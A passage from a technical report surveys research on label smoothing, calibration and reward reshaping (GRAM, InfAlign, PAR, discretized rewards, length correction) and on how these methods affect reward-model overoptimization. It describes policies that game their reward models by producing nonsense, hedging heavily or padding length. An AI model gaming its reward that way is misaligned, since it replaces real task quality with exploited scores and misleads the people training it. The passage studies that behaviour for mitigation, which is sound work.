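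The paper compares iterative smoothing with pessimism, which lowers the estimated reward of responses with little data. Iterative smoothing instead leaves such responses near their initial scores, so it is closer to neutral than pessimistic. Unlike temperature scaling, it can change the ranking of responses, because it shrinks the scores of rare responses more than those of common ones. It could therefore reduce overoptimization even in best-of-N.

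Language data complicate the argument because almost every pair of responses is unique. A reward model learns about a new pair from similar ones, and iterative smoothing will soften whichever labels the model fits poorly. Some of these labels will be wrong, but others will be correct judgments about unusual responses. For example, if the reward model has learned to favor padding, smoothing will weaken the labels of pairs in which judges rejected a padded answer.

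The method is meant to keep reward models from losing accuracy when they train for more than one pass over the data, and to keep gold reward from declining under heavy optimization. *Iterative Data Smoothing* reports better performance than traditional training. But an improvement in gold reward would not show that calibration caused it, because the method changes both the reward model's confidence and its ranking of rarely seen responses.

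### Smoothing in a generative reward model

GRAM uses uniform smoothing in a different type of reward model, a language model that reads a prompt and two responses and predicts the letter A or B to indicate which is better. To score a single response, GRAM compares it with a reference response in both orders and averages the two probabilities that it is better.

A model of this kind evaluates each pair separately, so its margins do not have to add up, and it can satisfy targets that an ordinary reward model cannot. In the earlier example, it could produce margins of 1.42, 1.42 and 2.05. The smoothed loss has the same formula for both kinds of model, but the targets conflict only when every margin is a difference between two fixed scores.

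The language model first learns to write pairs of responses without labels for which is better, then learns to predict preferences with ε = 0.1. The table shows the ranking accuracy of the 3-billion-parameter version. The familiar test pairs come from the same dataset as the training pairs, and the unfamiliar ones come from RewardBench.

| Reward model | Familiar pairs | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
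| Preference training only | 65.3% | 78.8% |
| Preference training with smoothing | 66.7% | 80.2% |
| Both stages, no smoothing | 68.4% | 82.1% |
| Both stages with smoothing | 70.6% | 83.6% |

Smoothing accounts for 1.5 of the 4.8 points gained on RewardBench, less than the first training stage contributed, although the paper calls smoothing critical. A standard form of smoothing, which presumably also moves some probability to tokens other than A and B, raised the two-stage model's accuracy by only 0.4 points.

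The best amount of smoothing depended on the test. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the 8-billion-parameter version had its highest reported accuracy, 71.9%, at ε of about 0.01. On the less familiar pairs in RewardBench, accuracy peaked at 85.1% with ε = 0.1 and fell with more smoothing. A developer who chose ε using the held-out pairs would therefore have smoothed too little for unfamiliar ones. Optimization also produces unfamiliar responses, but results on a fixed benchmark can't show that the same ε is best for them.

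The GRAM paper also trained policies with PPO and used GPT-4 to compare their responses with those of a reference system on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following. The table gives results for the larger reward models. Here "smoothing" means standard label smoothing, applied without the first training stage.

| Reward model | Familiar pairs | RewardBench | Policy's win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
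|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scores with added regularization | 72.7% | 77.4% | 5.3% | 4.1% |
| Generative | 66.8% | 80.0% | 6.8% | 5.8% |
| Generative with smoothing | 67.9% | 80.7% | 8.8% | 7.9% |
| Generative with some weights frozen | 65.4% | 82.6% | 8.0% | 7.8% |
| GRAM | 70.4% | 85.1% | 12.6% | 11.1% |

Label smoothing raised the win rate by about 2 points and RewardBench accuracy by only 0.7 points. Sampling error on a win rate of this size is about 1 point, so the improvement is suggestive but not certain. RewardBench accuracy ranked the five policies correctly apart from one close pair, but the reward model with the highest accuracy on familiar pairs produced the worst policy.

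Smoothing probably didn't help by making the size of the rewards better calibrated. The researchers standardized the rewards during PPO using the mean and variance of the previous 1,000 scores, which largely cancels a uniform change in scale. Smoothing may instead have helped by keeping scores from bunching at the top of their range. Since the score is a probability, two good responses with margins of 8 and 10 over the reference would both score above 0.999. Smaller margins would leave a larger difference between their scores, making the reward more informative whether or not the probabilities were accurate.

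This possibility is easy to test by comparing GRAM's probabilities with held-out preferences, but the GRAM paper reports no calibration error. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (Huang, Lu and Zeng, 2025) found that instruction tuning makes language models considerably less calibrated and proposes smoothing as a remedy. A generative reward model is also a fine-tuned language model, so it could benefit in the same way. However, the study concerns language models in general, not reward models under optimization.

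GRAM's gold curves are more encouraging than its win rates, for which the researchers chose the best checkpoint from each run. They used a separate reward model, trained on human preferences, as the gold standard and sampled up to 244 responses per prompt. Gold reward declined beyond a KL distance of about 3 (N = 54) with the other reward models, but not with GRAM. In PPO, the other models' gold scores began to fall early in training while their proxy scores rose, but GRAM's gold score kept rising. GRAM differed from the other models in its first training stage as well as in smoothing, so these curves don't show how much of the resistance came from smoothing.

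## When label smoothing damages later uses of a model

The GRAM experiments changed several things at once and did not measure calibration. Image classification experiments isolate the effect of smoothing better, because researchers have trained the same network with and without it and then tested both versions on a further task. Smoothed classifiers are usually better calibrated and often slightly more accurate, but they do worse on some of these later tasks.

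Label smoothing with K classes takes a share α of the target probability from the labelled class and spreads it evenly over all K classes, including the labelled one. With α = 0.1 and ten classes, the labelled class gets a target of 0.91 and each of the others gets 0.01. With two classes, the labelled class gets back half of α, so ε = 0.1 in the smoothed pairwise loss corresponds to α = 0.2.

### Teaching a smaller network

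Distillation trains a small network, the student, to copy the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. These outputs contain more information than the labels. If the teacher gives a handwritten 2 a small chance of being a 3, the student can learn that this particular 2 resembles a 3.

*When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) found that smoothing can make a teacher model more accurate but make a student trained to imitate it less accurate. On handwritten digits, a teacher trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, had a test error of 0.67%, and its student had 0.74%. A teacher trained with smoothing instead of dropout had a lower error, 0.59%, but its student's error was 0.91%, which is 17 more mistakes on the 10,000 test digits than the other student made. Because the teachers differed in both dropout and smoothing, the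 comparison doesn't isolate the effect of smoothing.

A second experiment, on small photographs in ten classes, varied only the amount of smoothing, α. Raising α as far as 0.6 made the teacher more accurate. However, students of the smoothed teachers did no better, and sometimes worse, than students trained directly on smoothed labels, while students of the teacher trained without smoothing did better.

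Müller and colleagues found that label smoothing cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 15.0% to 2.4% for a classifier with 100 classes and from 7.1% to 3.5% for one trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They did not report the calibration of the networks they used as teachers, so the evidence that a well-calibrated network can be a bad teacher comes from combining separate experiments.

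They attribute this to smoothing's effect on the network's last hidden layer, whose activations determine the logits, the raw class scores that the network converts to probabilities. Smoothing gives every wrong class the same target, so training pushes each example's activations to an equal distance from all the wrong classes. Examples of one class then form a tight cluster, and a 2 that looks like a 3 produces nearly the same output as a 2 that looks like a 7. The student can no longer learn these resemblances from the teacher. To check this, the researchers estimated how much information the difference between two logits contained about which of 600 training images the network had seen. Late in training with smoothing, it contained little information beyond the image's class.

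If this explanation is right, calibration did not cause the damage. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE of the two classifiers to 2.1% and 2.2% without changing their hidden layers.

An experiment on machine translation also found that calibration did not fully account for a model's usefulness, although in this case smoothing helped. A translation model chooses its output by beam search, which builds a sentence word by word while keeping the candidates to which the model assigns the highest probability. Smoothing improved the translations and the model's calibration, lowering ECE from 5.6% to 1.9%. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE of the model trained without smoothing to 1.8%, but recovered only part of the improvement in translation quality, so most of the benefit came from something other than calibration.

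### The dispute over distillation

*Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reached the opposite conclusion about students. On ImageNet, replacing an ordinary teacher with one trained with label smoothing raised a small student's accuracy from 71.4% to 71.8% and a larger student's from 76.3% to 77.1%. The gains were bigger on a dataset of 200 bird species, at 1.3 and 1.4 percentage points, but the smoothed teacher was also 1.6 points more accurate than the ordinary one on that dataset.

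Shen and colleagues agree that smoothing erases information, but argue that the loss mainly affects classes that are easy to tell apart. A student model gains little from information about how much a poodle resembles a fish. For similar classes, such as toy and miniature poodles, smoothing produces tighter clusters that are also farther apart, which makes the distinction easier to learn. However, they found that smoothing itself usually lowered accuracy when some classes had far fewer examples than others, and that its average benefit shrank from 0.9 points with 100 classes to 0.2 with 1,000.

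*Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility* (Chandrasegaran, Tran and colleagues, 2022) traced the disagreement to the distillation temperature. Dividing the teacher's logits by a temperature T above 1 before the student copies them gives unlikely classes more weight. If the teacher considers one class 100 times as likely as another, the ratio falls to 10 at T = 2 and to 4.6 at T = 3. The classes most similar to the correct one gain the most influence, so the student's clusters for similar classes move back together and the smoothed teacher loses its advantage.

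The table shows student accuracy on ImageNet for teachers trained with α = 0 and α = 0.1.

| Temperature | Small student, ordinary teacher | Small student, smoothed teacher | Larger student, ordinary teacher | Larger student, smoothed teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.5% | 71.6% | 76.5% | 77.0% |
| 2 | 71.3% | 68.4% | 76.2% | 76.1% |
| 3 | 69.6% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 75.8% |
| 64 | 66.2% | 65.5% | 74.3% | 74.6% |

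When the temperature rose from T = 1 to T = 3, the small student lost 5 points with the smoothed teacher but only 2 with the ordinary one. The larger student did about as well or better with the smoothed teacher at every temperature.

Chandrasegaran and colleagues' account fits the original experiment on digits, where the student matched the teacher's logits directly, which is equivalent to using a high temperature. It doesn't explain the experiment on photographs, where Müller and colleagues used T = 1 for the smoothed teachers and still found no benefit. Smoothing can evidently harm distillation, but the harm depends on the student and the settings.

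### Deciding when to abstain

Selective classification is closer to this report's subject, because its results depend on how a model ranks its predictions. A selective classifier answers when its confidence is above a threshold and abstains otherwise. Its coverage is the share of cases it answers, and its risk is the error rate among those answers. A good selective classifier gives its correct predictions higher confidence than its mistakes, whether or not the confidence values are accurate probabilities.

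Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, trained networks from scratch, varying only the smoothing strength α from 0 to 0.3. They tested a convolutional network and a vision transformer on ImageNet, and a third network that labels every pixel of a street scene. Smoothing often reduced the error rate when the networks had to answer every case. As the networks abstained on more cases, the smoothed ones became less accurate than the ordinary ones on the cases they still answered, and more smoothing made this worse. To keep the error rate on answered ImageNet cases to 1%, every smoothed network had to abstain on almost all of them.

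In one street scene, both the ordinary and the smoothed network misclassified part of a sidewalk as road. These pixels were among the ordinary network's uncertain predictions but among the smoothed network's most confident ones.

The researchers also mixed the 40,000 ImageNet photographs in their test set with about 51,000 sketches of the same kinds of objects, which the networks had not trained on. The table gives the number of errors among the most confident 10% of predictions (about 9,100 predictions in each case).

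| α | Errors, convolutional network | Risk | Errors, vision transformer | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 168 | 1.8% | 125 | 1.4% |
| 0.1 | 470 | 5.2% | 260 | 2.9% |
| 0.2 | 774 | 8.5% | 357 | 3.9% |
| 0.3 | 905 | 10.0% | 548 | 6.0% |

Most of the convolutional network's increase came from sketches. With α = 0.3, the network accepted about twice as many sketches as it did without smoothing, and its error rate on accepted sketches rose from 6% to 27%. Its error rate on accepted photographs rose from 1.2% to 3.8%. Smoothing therefore did the most damage on unfamiliar images, even though it lowered the overall error rate on the same mixture.

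Smoothing also worsened selective classification in smaller experiments on photographs in 100 classes, film reviews and two sets of customer records. The effect was weaker on the customer records, and Xia and colleagues warn that the networks made too few errors on them for precise estimates.

### The logit-gradient argument

Xia and colleagues explain the damage by comparing how the two losses change the logits during training. Let q be the network's probability for a class and p the true probability. The slope of each loss with respect to that class's logit is

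ordinary loss: q − p

smoothed loss: q − [(1 − α)p + α/K]

and smoothing therefore adds

α(p − 1/K).

Training moves a logit against the slope of the loss, so a positive addition to the slope pushes the logit down. For the class the network predicts, p is the chance that the prediction is right. Smoothing therefore pushes the top logit down more when the prediction is more likely to be right.

Suppose a network with 1,000 classes is equally confident in its predictions for two photographs, but the first has a 95% chance of being right and the second 50%. With α = 0.1, smoothing adds a downward push of 0.095 to the top logit for the first prediction and 0.050 for the second. This effect alone would leave the network more confident in the second prediction, which is less likely to be right.

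The argument does not apply to a network that fits its targets perfectly. Its confidence would be (1 − α)p + α/K, which increases with p, so smoothing would lower all its confidences without changing their order. Xia and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that real networks fit some kinds of data better than others.

Their argument also explains the direction of the effect better than its size. The ordinary part of the loss pushes the two photographs apart in the right order, with slopes that differ by 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45. Smoothing with α = 0.1 multiplies this difference by 1 − α, which reduces it to 0.405. Weakening the correcting signal by 10% seems too small a change to explain why risk nearly tripled, so the effect must build up over training or involve something else as well.

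Measurements on test images support the central claim. Among predictions with the same confidence, the smoothed network's mistakes tended to have higher top logits than its correct answers, while the ordinary network's mistakes and correct answers had similar top logits.

### Repairing the order after training

A high top logit is therefore a warning sign in a smoothed network, and a repair can use it without retraining. The method, which Cattelan and Silva proposed earlier, is called logit normalization. It subtracts the mean from an example's logits, divides the largest by the overall size of the set, and uses the result in place of the usual confidence:

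confidence = max(v) / (Σ |v_k|^p)^(1/p)

Here v stands for the centered logits, and p is an exponent between 1 and 8 that the researchers chose on validation data. This p is unrelated to the probability above.

Suppose only the top two logits are large enough to matter. Logits of 4 and 2 give the same probability, 88%, as logits of 7 and 5, because softmax depends only on their difference. Normalizing with an exponent of 2 gives 0.89 for the first pair and 0.81 for the second. The repair therefore lowers confidence in the prediction with larger logits, which is more likely to be a mistake in a smoothed network.

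Normalization made the smoothed networks perform nearly as well as the ordinary ones at low coverage, and they kept their better accuracy at full coverage. It did almost nothing for networks trained without smoothing, whose top logits contained no such sign of likely error. In the street scenes, some confident mistakes remained after normalization. The improvement in the smoothed networks suggests that smoothing kept the information needed to rank the predictions but moved it to a part of the output that the usual confidence score doesn't use.

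### Using the features for new tasks

Label smoothing can hurt transfer learning, the reuse of a trained network for a new task. In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained ImageNet networks with nine loss functions, froze them, and fitted a simple classifier to their last hidden layer for each of eight other image collections. Compared with the ordinary loss, label smoothing raised ImageNet accuracy from 77.0% to 77.6% and cut ECE from 7.3% to 1.6%, but it lowered accuracy on seven of the eight new tasks. The largest drop was in recognizing car models, from 60.3% to 54.8%.

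Accuracy rose only for cat and dog breeds, from 92.0% to 92.9%. The researchers' explanation is that smoothing draws the examples of each class closer together, which helps a model recognize the same classes again but discards detail that would distinguish new ones. The result for breeds fits this explanation, since 25 of the 37 breeds are also ImageNet classes.

Across the losses, tighter clustering of classes predicted worse transfer. Calibration doesn't account for these differences. A loss based on the cosine of the angle between features and class weights gave an ECE of 6.6%, slightly better than the ordinary loss, yet transfer accuracy at identifying car models fell to 36.7%.

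When Kornblith and colleagues fine-tuned all of the network's weights on the new tasks, the harm disappeared. Average accuracy was 86.2% with the ordinary loss and 86.3% with smoothing. Developers usually fine-tune a language model's weights when they turn it into a reward model, so smoothing at an earlier stage may have little effect on the reward model. Smoothing during reward model training is different because the developer uses the resulting scores directly.

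The calibration results from the same study are consistent with the damage to selective classification. After temperature scaling, which corrects the scale of a network's confidence with a single constant, the ordinary network had a lower log loss (0.917) than the smoothed one (0.941), although the smoothed network was more accurate. Log loss is lower when a network is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, so the ordinary network's rescaled probabilities were more informative.

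### Smoothing in language model fine-tuning

Huang and colleagues studied overconfidence after instruction tuning. They fine-tuned three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on three instruction datasets, with and without label smoothing of 0.1, and tested them on three sets of multiple-choice questions. Smoothing reduced ECE in all 27 comparisons and barely changed accuracy. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model fine-tuned on one of the datasets, ECE on a broad knowledge test fell from 5.0% to 1.2%, and accuracy from 65.1% to 64.6%.

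The benefit of smoothing shrank in the smaller Llama 3 models, with 3 billion and 1 billion parameters. A language model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary from a hidden vector, and the length of that vector limits how large the logits can get. With a short vector and a very large vocabulary, the probability has to stay spread over many tokens, so the model cannot become very confident. Smoothing corrects overconfidence, so it helps such a model little.

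Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters seems to be an exception. It has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens and a fairly small hidden vector, yet label smoothing reduced its ECE from 34.1% to 2.0% in one comparison. The paper attributes this to the model's cap on its logits, which supposedly allows more confidence. This part of the explanation is unconvincing because a cap by itself makes probabilities less extreme.

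The limit probably matters little for an ordinary reward model, which outputs one score instead of a logit for every token. It could affect a generative reward model such as GRAM, which uses the full vocabulary. The study does not report whether smoothed language models still assign more confidence to their correct answers than to their mistakes, which the image classifiers failed to do.

### How far the analogy with reward models goes

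These findings suggest that label smoothing could increase overoptimization while improving calibration. Best-of-N depends on the order of the highest scores, and smoothing damaged the order of image classifiers' most confident predictions. Extending this result to reward models is an inference, because no study appears to have tested it.

The gradient argument carries over to two outcomes. Let p now be the chance that judges prefer the response that the reward model scores higher. Averaged over the judges' choices, smoothing adds

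ε(2p − 1)

to the slope of the pairwise loss, so it holds down a margin most when the ranking is probably right. If p is below 50%, the addition is negative and smoothing props up a wrong margin. The film reviews and customer records tested by Xia and colleagues also had only two outcomes, and smoothing harmed the order of predictions there. However, those experiments used targets of 0.7 and 0.3, equivalent to ε = 0.3, which is much stronger than the 0.1 used for GRAM.

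A selective classifier compares its confidence across separate cases, while a reward model ranks responses to the same prompt. Suppose smoothing makes a reward model too confident about one pair of responses and not confident enough about another. A system that abstained on uncertain pairs would perform worse, but the reward model could still rank the responses within each pair correctly.

A predictor that could assign any probability to each pair, and that fitted its smoothed targets, would still rank the preferred response higher in every pair. Xia's argument therefore gives reason to doubt the ranking only if the reward model fits some pairs badly or has to compromise between conflicting targets, as ordinary reward models do.

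When two responses are each compared with the same third response, the reward model's relative confidence in the two comparisons can determine how it ranks the two responses. Suppose A and B both score 2.2 above C, which implies 90% confidence that each is better than C. Judges prefer A to C 95% of the time but B to C only 60%, perhaps because B has an unfamiliar flaw, so the reward model should learn to score A above B. The slopes of the loss for the two pairs differ by 0.35 under the ordinary loss and by 0.28 with ε = 0.1, so smoothing weakens the correction by a fifth but does not reverse it. If training ends early or includes few examples like B, B is more likely to remain overrated and at the top.

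The analogy between selective classification and best-of-N is closest for reward models that output the probability that an answer is correct. Best-of-64 with such a model keeps the answer with the highest confidence, much as a selective classifier would at a coverage of about 1.6%. Smoothing did the most harm at low coverage. GRAM's scores are similar, since each is the probability that a response beats a reference. Some of the harm might still not carry over, because if smoothing raised confidence equally for every answer to a hard question, selective classification would get worse but best-of-N would choose the same answers.

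Other parts of the classifier evidence do not carry over directly to preference pairs. Müller's explanation depends on similarities among several wrong classes, and a pair has only one wrong answer. Logit normalization would not work on a single pair, because the two centered logits are equal and opposite, and dividing the larger by their norm gives the same number for every pair. A developer whose smoothed reward model had lost its ordering would therefore need a different fix.

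The available results on reward models do not suggest serious damage. In Wang and colleagues' GRAM experiments, even standard smoothing without the first training stage raised accuracy by 0.9 points on familiar pairs and 0.2 on RewardBench. But smoothed image classifiers were often more accurate too, and their problem appeared only among the most confident predictions. A direct test would be to train reward models on the same comparisons with and without smoothing, have them score the same large pool of answers to problems with known solutions, and compare how often each model's 1% highest-scoring answers are correct.

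## Experiments that recalibrate or reshape rewards before optimization

A developer can transform a finished reward model's scores before optimizing a policy against them, rather than changing how the model trains, as label smoothing does. If two training runs differ only in that transformation, any difference between the policies comes from the transformation or from chance. Such experiments are therefore better evidence about cause than correlations across reward models.

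Transforming a reward model's scores could reduce overoptimization by making the model's confidence match its accuracy, by limiting what a policy gains from extreme scores, or by correcting the ranking of responses. Researchers have called all three "calibration". Reinforcement learning can benefit from any of them, but best-of-N and DPO on the highest- and lowest-scored responses can benefit only from a changed ranking.

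### Scores as ranks within a prompt

Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, replace each score with a quantile, the share of the starting policy's responses to the same prompt that score lower. They estimate this share from 100 responses per prompt, sampled before training. A response that outscores 83 of the 100 gets a reward of 0.83, and ties count as half.

They describe ordinary reward models as miscalibrated because their scores do not line up with these quantiles. For ten prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data, they plotted the scores of 100 responses against their ranks. Most of the plots were far from the straight line that would indicate perfect calibration, and the size of the deviation varied by prompt. This test does not use human judgments. A reward model whose margins match human preferences exactly would fail the test whenever most responses are of middling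 quality, because their scores would bunch together.

Quantile rewards put all prompts on the same scale, so under a KL penalty the best policy moves the same KL distance on every prompt. With raw scores, the distance depends on how spread out the scores are. In the Gaussian model, it equals the variance of a prompt's scores divided by 2β². With β = 0.5, this distance is 8 for a prompt whose scores have a standard deviation of 2, but only 0.5 for one with a standard deviation of 0.5.

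Exact quantiles preserve the order of responses to a prompt. With estimated quantiles, any response that outscores all 100 samples gets the maximum reward of 1, so a policy that has reached this point gets no more reward for raising the original score.

Balashankar and colleagues trained policies with PPO and used a larger reward model as the gold standard. On helpfulness and harmlessness, quantile rewards produced a higher win rate against the starting policy than the original scores did at the same KL distance. On summarization, they matched the best existing methods. Quantile rewards also performed about as well as group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and normalizes their scores by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. GRPO puts scores for different prompts on a common scale without quantiles, so the common scale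 may account for much of the gain.

The paper's main proposal adds a second transformation for policies that developers will later use with best-of-N. It replaces the quantile u with e^(tu), where a larger t puts more weight on the best responses. At t = 10, moving from the 90th to the 100th percentile raises the reward 55 times as much as moving from the 50th to the 60th. Compared with the best alternative method, this raised the win rate under best-of-4 by up to 3% on helpfulness and 8% on summarization. For harmlessness, the researchers considered an attacker who samples four responses and uses the worst. A negative t, which penalizes bad responses most heavily, improved the win rate in that setting by up to 5%. The best-of-4 gains came from strengthening the incentive at high scores, so improving a policy does not always require weakening that incentive.

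*InfAlign* also reports that calibration reduces reward hacking, but it tested this without training a policy, so the result does not show how a policy would behave during optimization. The researchers added a phrase such as "Sure" to the preferred responses in the reward models' training data, then tested the models on pairs where the worse response contained the phrase. The calibrated models were more accurate. Converting rewards to exact quantiles cannot change accuracy on pairs of responses to the same prompt, because it preserves their order, though the ceiling could turn some mistakes into ties.

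### A reward that levels off

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose Preference As Reward (PAR), which limits the incentive more directly. The starting policy writes a reference response to each prompt, and the reward is

σ(score of the policy's response − score of the reference response).

The reshaped reward is the reward model's implied probability that the new response is better than the reference. It preserves the ranking but changes less as scores become more extreme. Raising the new response's score margin over the reference from 0 to 1 adds 0.23 to the reshaped reward, while raising it from 4 to 5 adds only 0.01.

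The researchers trained Gemma2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter language model, using PPO with different versions of the reward. The table shows length-adjusted win rates against the starting policy on AlpacaEval 2.0, as judged by the language model DeepSeek-V3. The best checkpoint is the one with the highest win rate on a separate test set.

| Reward | After one pass through the data | Best checkpoint |
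|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% | 70.6% |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| Log-sigmoid of the score minus a high reference score | 47.6% | 72.2% |
| PAR | 70.8% | 69.4% |

When trained on the original scores, the policy ended up producing nonsense. Asked to help with a presentation on chip design in aerospace, it wrote about "enchanting architectural mosaics". PAR prevented this, but its best checkpoint was no better than the best checkpoints from the other runs. A developer with a trustworthy judge could have stopped the ordinary run early and had an equally good policy.

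The failures show that a bound has to be in the right place. Clipping failed even though it limits every reward, probably because the limits rise with the policy's average score. Rescaling by the running minimum and maximum worked for one pass through the data but not for two. PAR, whose ceiling is tied to a fixed reference response, worked for both passes. A steeper sigmoid that rises fastest at a margin of 3 led to reward hacking late in training, although it has the same upper limit as PAR. Fu and colleagues attribute this to its slow start and abrupt leveling off. The steeper sigmoid also rewards the policy most for gaining score in a range where PAR has almost leveled off.

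This study also measured calibration during optimization by comparing the reward model's implied preference for each policy over the starting policy with the win rate that DeepSeek-V3 gave it. The two agreed well at first, but once the implied preference passed about 0.8, the win rate fell suddenly. The reward model was well calibrated on early policies but badly overconfident about later ones. PAR kept the policy mostly in the range where the reward model was still reliable, rather than correcting this overconfidence.

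PAR is one of the few methods for which the scale of the margins should matter. Suppose a reward model is overconfident and a developer halves its margins to calibrate it. At an original margin of 4, a small further increase in score would then add about three times as much reward as before, because the sigmoid levels off later. Calibration would strengthen the incentive to keep raising the score, so an overconfident reward model might be safer with PAR than a calibrated one.

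The exact slope may not matter much, however. Fu and colleagues also tried sigmoids that doubled or tripled the margins and a similar function, the hyperbolic tangent. All of these did better than their counterparts without a reference response, though at most one of the slopes can match the true preference rates. The paper's proof that the standard sigmoid minimizes the variance of the training signal is mistaken. The proof assumes normally distributed margins and tries to minimize the average squared reward, but that average is 0.293 for the standard sigmoid, σ(z), and 0.251 for the flatter σ(z/10).

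A reward that levels off reduces the incentive to exploit the reward model but doesn't remove it. At the KL penalty of 0.005 used in the experiments, the exact optimal policy would multiply the starting policy's probability of a response with a margin of 8 by a factor about 34 times as large as for one with a margin of 4. With the original scores, the factor would be e^800 times as large. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained with Anthropic's helpfulness data, PAR kept the win rate above 60% for a long stretch of training but showed signs of reward hacking near the end.

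### Treating nearly equal scores as ties

A policy can also exploit small score differences between equally good responses to the same prompt. If the reward model scores one style slightly higher, training will push the policy toward that style. GRPO makes this worse by dividing by the standard deviation of the scores. If four correct responses score 5.0 and four others score 5.1, the normalized rewards are −1 and +1, the same as if the scores had been 0 and 10.

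Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, call this problem oversensitivity. On a prompt asking for a 2019 Wimbledon winner, a leading reward model gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. Farah's score was slightly lower than an incorrect answer's. A calibrated reward model would give two equally good answers nearly equal scores, so oversensitivity can be seen as overconfidence about ties. Most benchmarks cannot detect it because one answer in each of their pairs is always labeled better.

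The paper separates two properties that ordinary accuracy combines:

discriminative ability = P(score of A > score of B + ε, when A is better)

specificity = P(the scores differ by at most ε, when A and B are equally good)

The tolerance ε sets how small a score difference must be to count as a tie. A reward model can rank every unequal pair correctly and still have low specificity. Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5 for good responses and between −0.5 and 0.5 for bad ones. With ε = 0.1, discriminative ability is 99.5% but specificity is 19%. Converting every score above 0.5 to 1 and the rest to 0 raises both to 100%.

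In practice, nobody knows where to put the threshold, so Viswanathan and colleagues estimate it by scoring each response four times, each time with a random 2% of the network's activations switched off. The spread of the four scores indicates how uncertain the reward model is. The method groups responses whose scores are probably within a chosen distance of each other and gives the groups consecutive whole-number rewards. This creates ties and evens out the gaps between groups, but it should rarely reverse the order of two responses.

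The table shows the effect on four reward models for prompts with several correct answers. The last column is the benchmark's usual accuracy measure, which requires every correct answer to score above every wrong one.

| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Usual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% → 97.4% | 42.4% → 52.5% | 99.0% → 74.5% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% → 96.0% | 45.2% → 50.4% | 88.2% → 67.7% |
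| GRM | 97.0% → 82.6% | 41.4% → 78.5% | 83.3% → 35.3% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% → 85.4% | 35.4% → 56.0% | 68.6% → 36.3% |

Grouping made every reward model much worse by the usual measure. The researchers built a reward model with a known flaw to test whether grouping made reward models better for training. Most of its training pairs compared a response that followed instructions with one that did not. In the other 10% or 20%, the responses were equally correct, and the preferred one used hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe".

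Policies trained with GRPO on the original scores first got better at following instructions and then got worse. With 20% hedging pairs, they learned to hedge heavily and did worse on the task. Grouping the scores limited the hedging and preserved task performance. This is a direct test of resistance to overoptimization, because a program checked whether the policies followed instructions and the researchers tracked performance throughout training. It also shows that GRPO does not always prevent reward hacking, although Fu and colleagues saw none in their GRPO experiments.

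Clipping extreme scores worked well with 10% hedging pairs but failed badly with 20%. Clipping does not help when the policy can exploit differences in the middle of the range. Grouping is also limited, because a bias wider than a group will still put equally good responses in different groups.

The benefit was less consistent with the four existing reward models. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model against each one at two KL penalties and tested the policies on instruction following and two sets of math problems. Of the 24 comparisons, they count 10 clear improvements and no clear losses. With GRM and the lower penalty, training on the original scores reduced accuracy on MATH from 47.2% to 39.5%, while training on grouped scores left it at 45.9%. With the higher penalty, the results were almost the same, at 48.5% and 49.0%, so a stronger KL penalty gave most of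 the same protection. One of the three runs with grouped scores from Skywork V2 failed on MATH, which lowered the average from 51.6% to 33.4%. The researchers don't count this as a clear loss because the results varied so much between runs.

### Subtracting the effect of length

The transformations described so far leave the ranking mostly unchanged, so they cannot help much when the reward model scores the wrong response clearly higher. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) corrects one common cause of such errors, a bias toward long responses. It fits a smooth curve that predicts a response's score from its length alone, then subtracts the prediction from the actual score.

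For example, suppose responses of 1,000 characters score 2.0 on average and those of 2,000 characters score 3.5. A 1,000-character response that scores 2.6 then has a corrected score of 0.6, while a 2,000-character response that scores 3.8 has a corrected score of 0.3. The correction reverses their ranking because the shorter response scores further above the average for its length. The method needs no human labels, but it assumes that length is unrelated to quality. Where longer responses are better, it subtracts too much, so it also has a setting that removes only part of the length effect.

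Across 33 reward models, the correction raised accuracy on RewardBench by 3.1 percentage points on average, compared with 2.2 for a fixed penalty per character. The average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02.

To test the effect on policies, the researchers scored five responses to each of about 60,000 prompts, then trained language models with DPO on each prompt's highest- and lowest-scored responses. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

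| Language model and reward model | Before DPO | Original scores | Length penalty | Length correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, FsfairX | 23.9% | 41.8% | 50.0% | 51.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, GRM | 23.9% | 41.0% | 48.4% | 50.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B, FsfairX | 47.0% | 62.8% | 67.5% | 69.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B, GRM | 47.0% | 63.2% | 66.3% | 70.5% |

Because this training uses only the order of the scores, the gains must come from choosing different responses. The fixed penalty produced most of the improvement, so the developer mainly needed to know which bias to remove.

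AlpacaEval's adjustment for length favors any method that keeps responses short, but correcting the reward scores also reduced the damage that DPO did to other abilities. With GRM, Gemma's average over eight standard benchmarks fell from 63.7 to 55.3 after training on the original scores and to 58.3 after training on the corrected ones. All the scored responses came from the model before training, so, as in LMArena's experiment, the policy had no opportunity to develop a new way of exploiting the reward model.

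### Weights fitted to the gold reward

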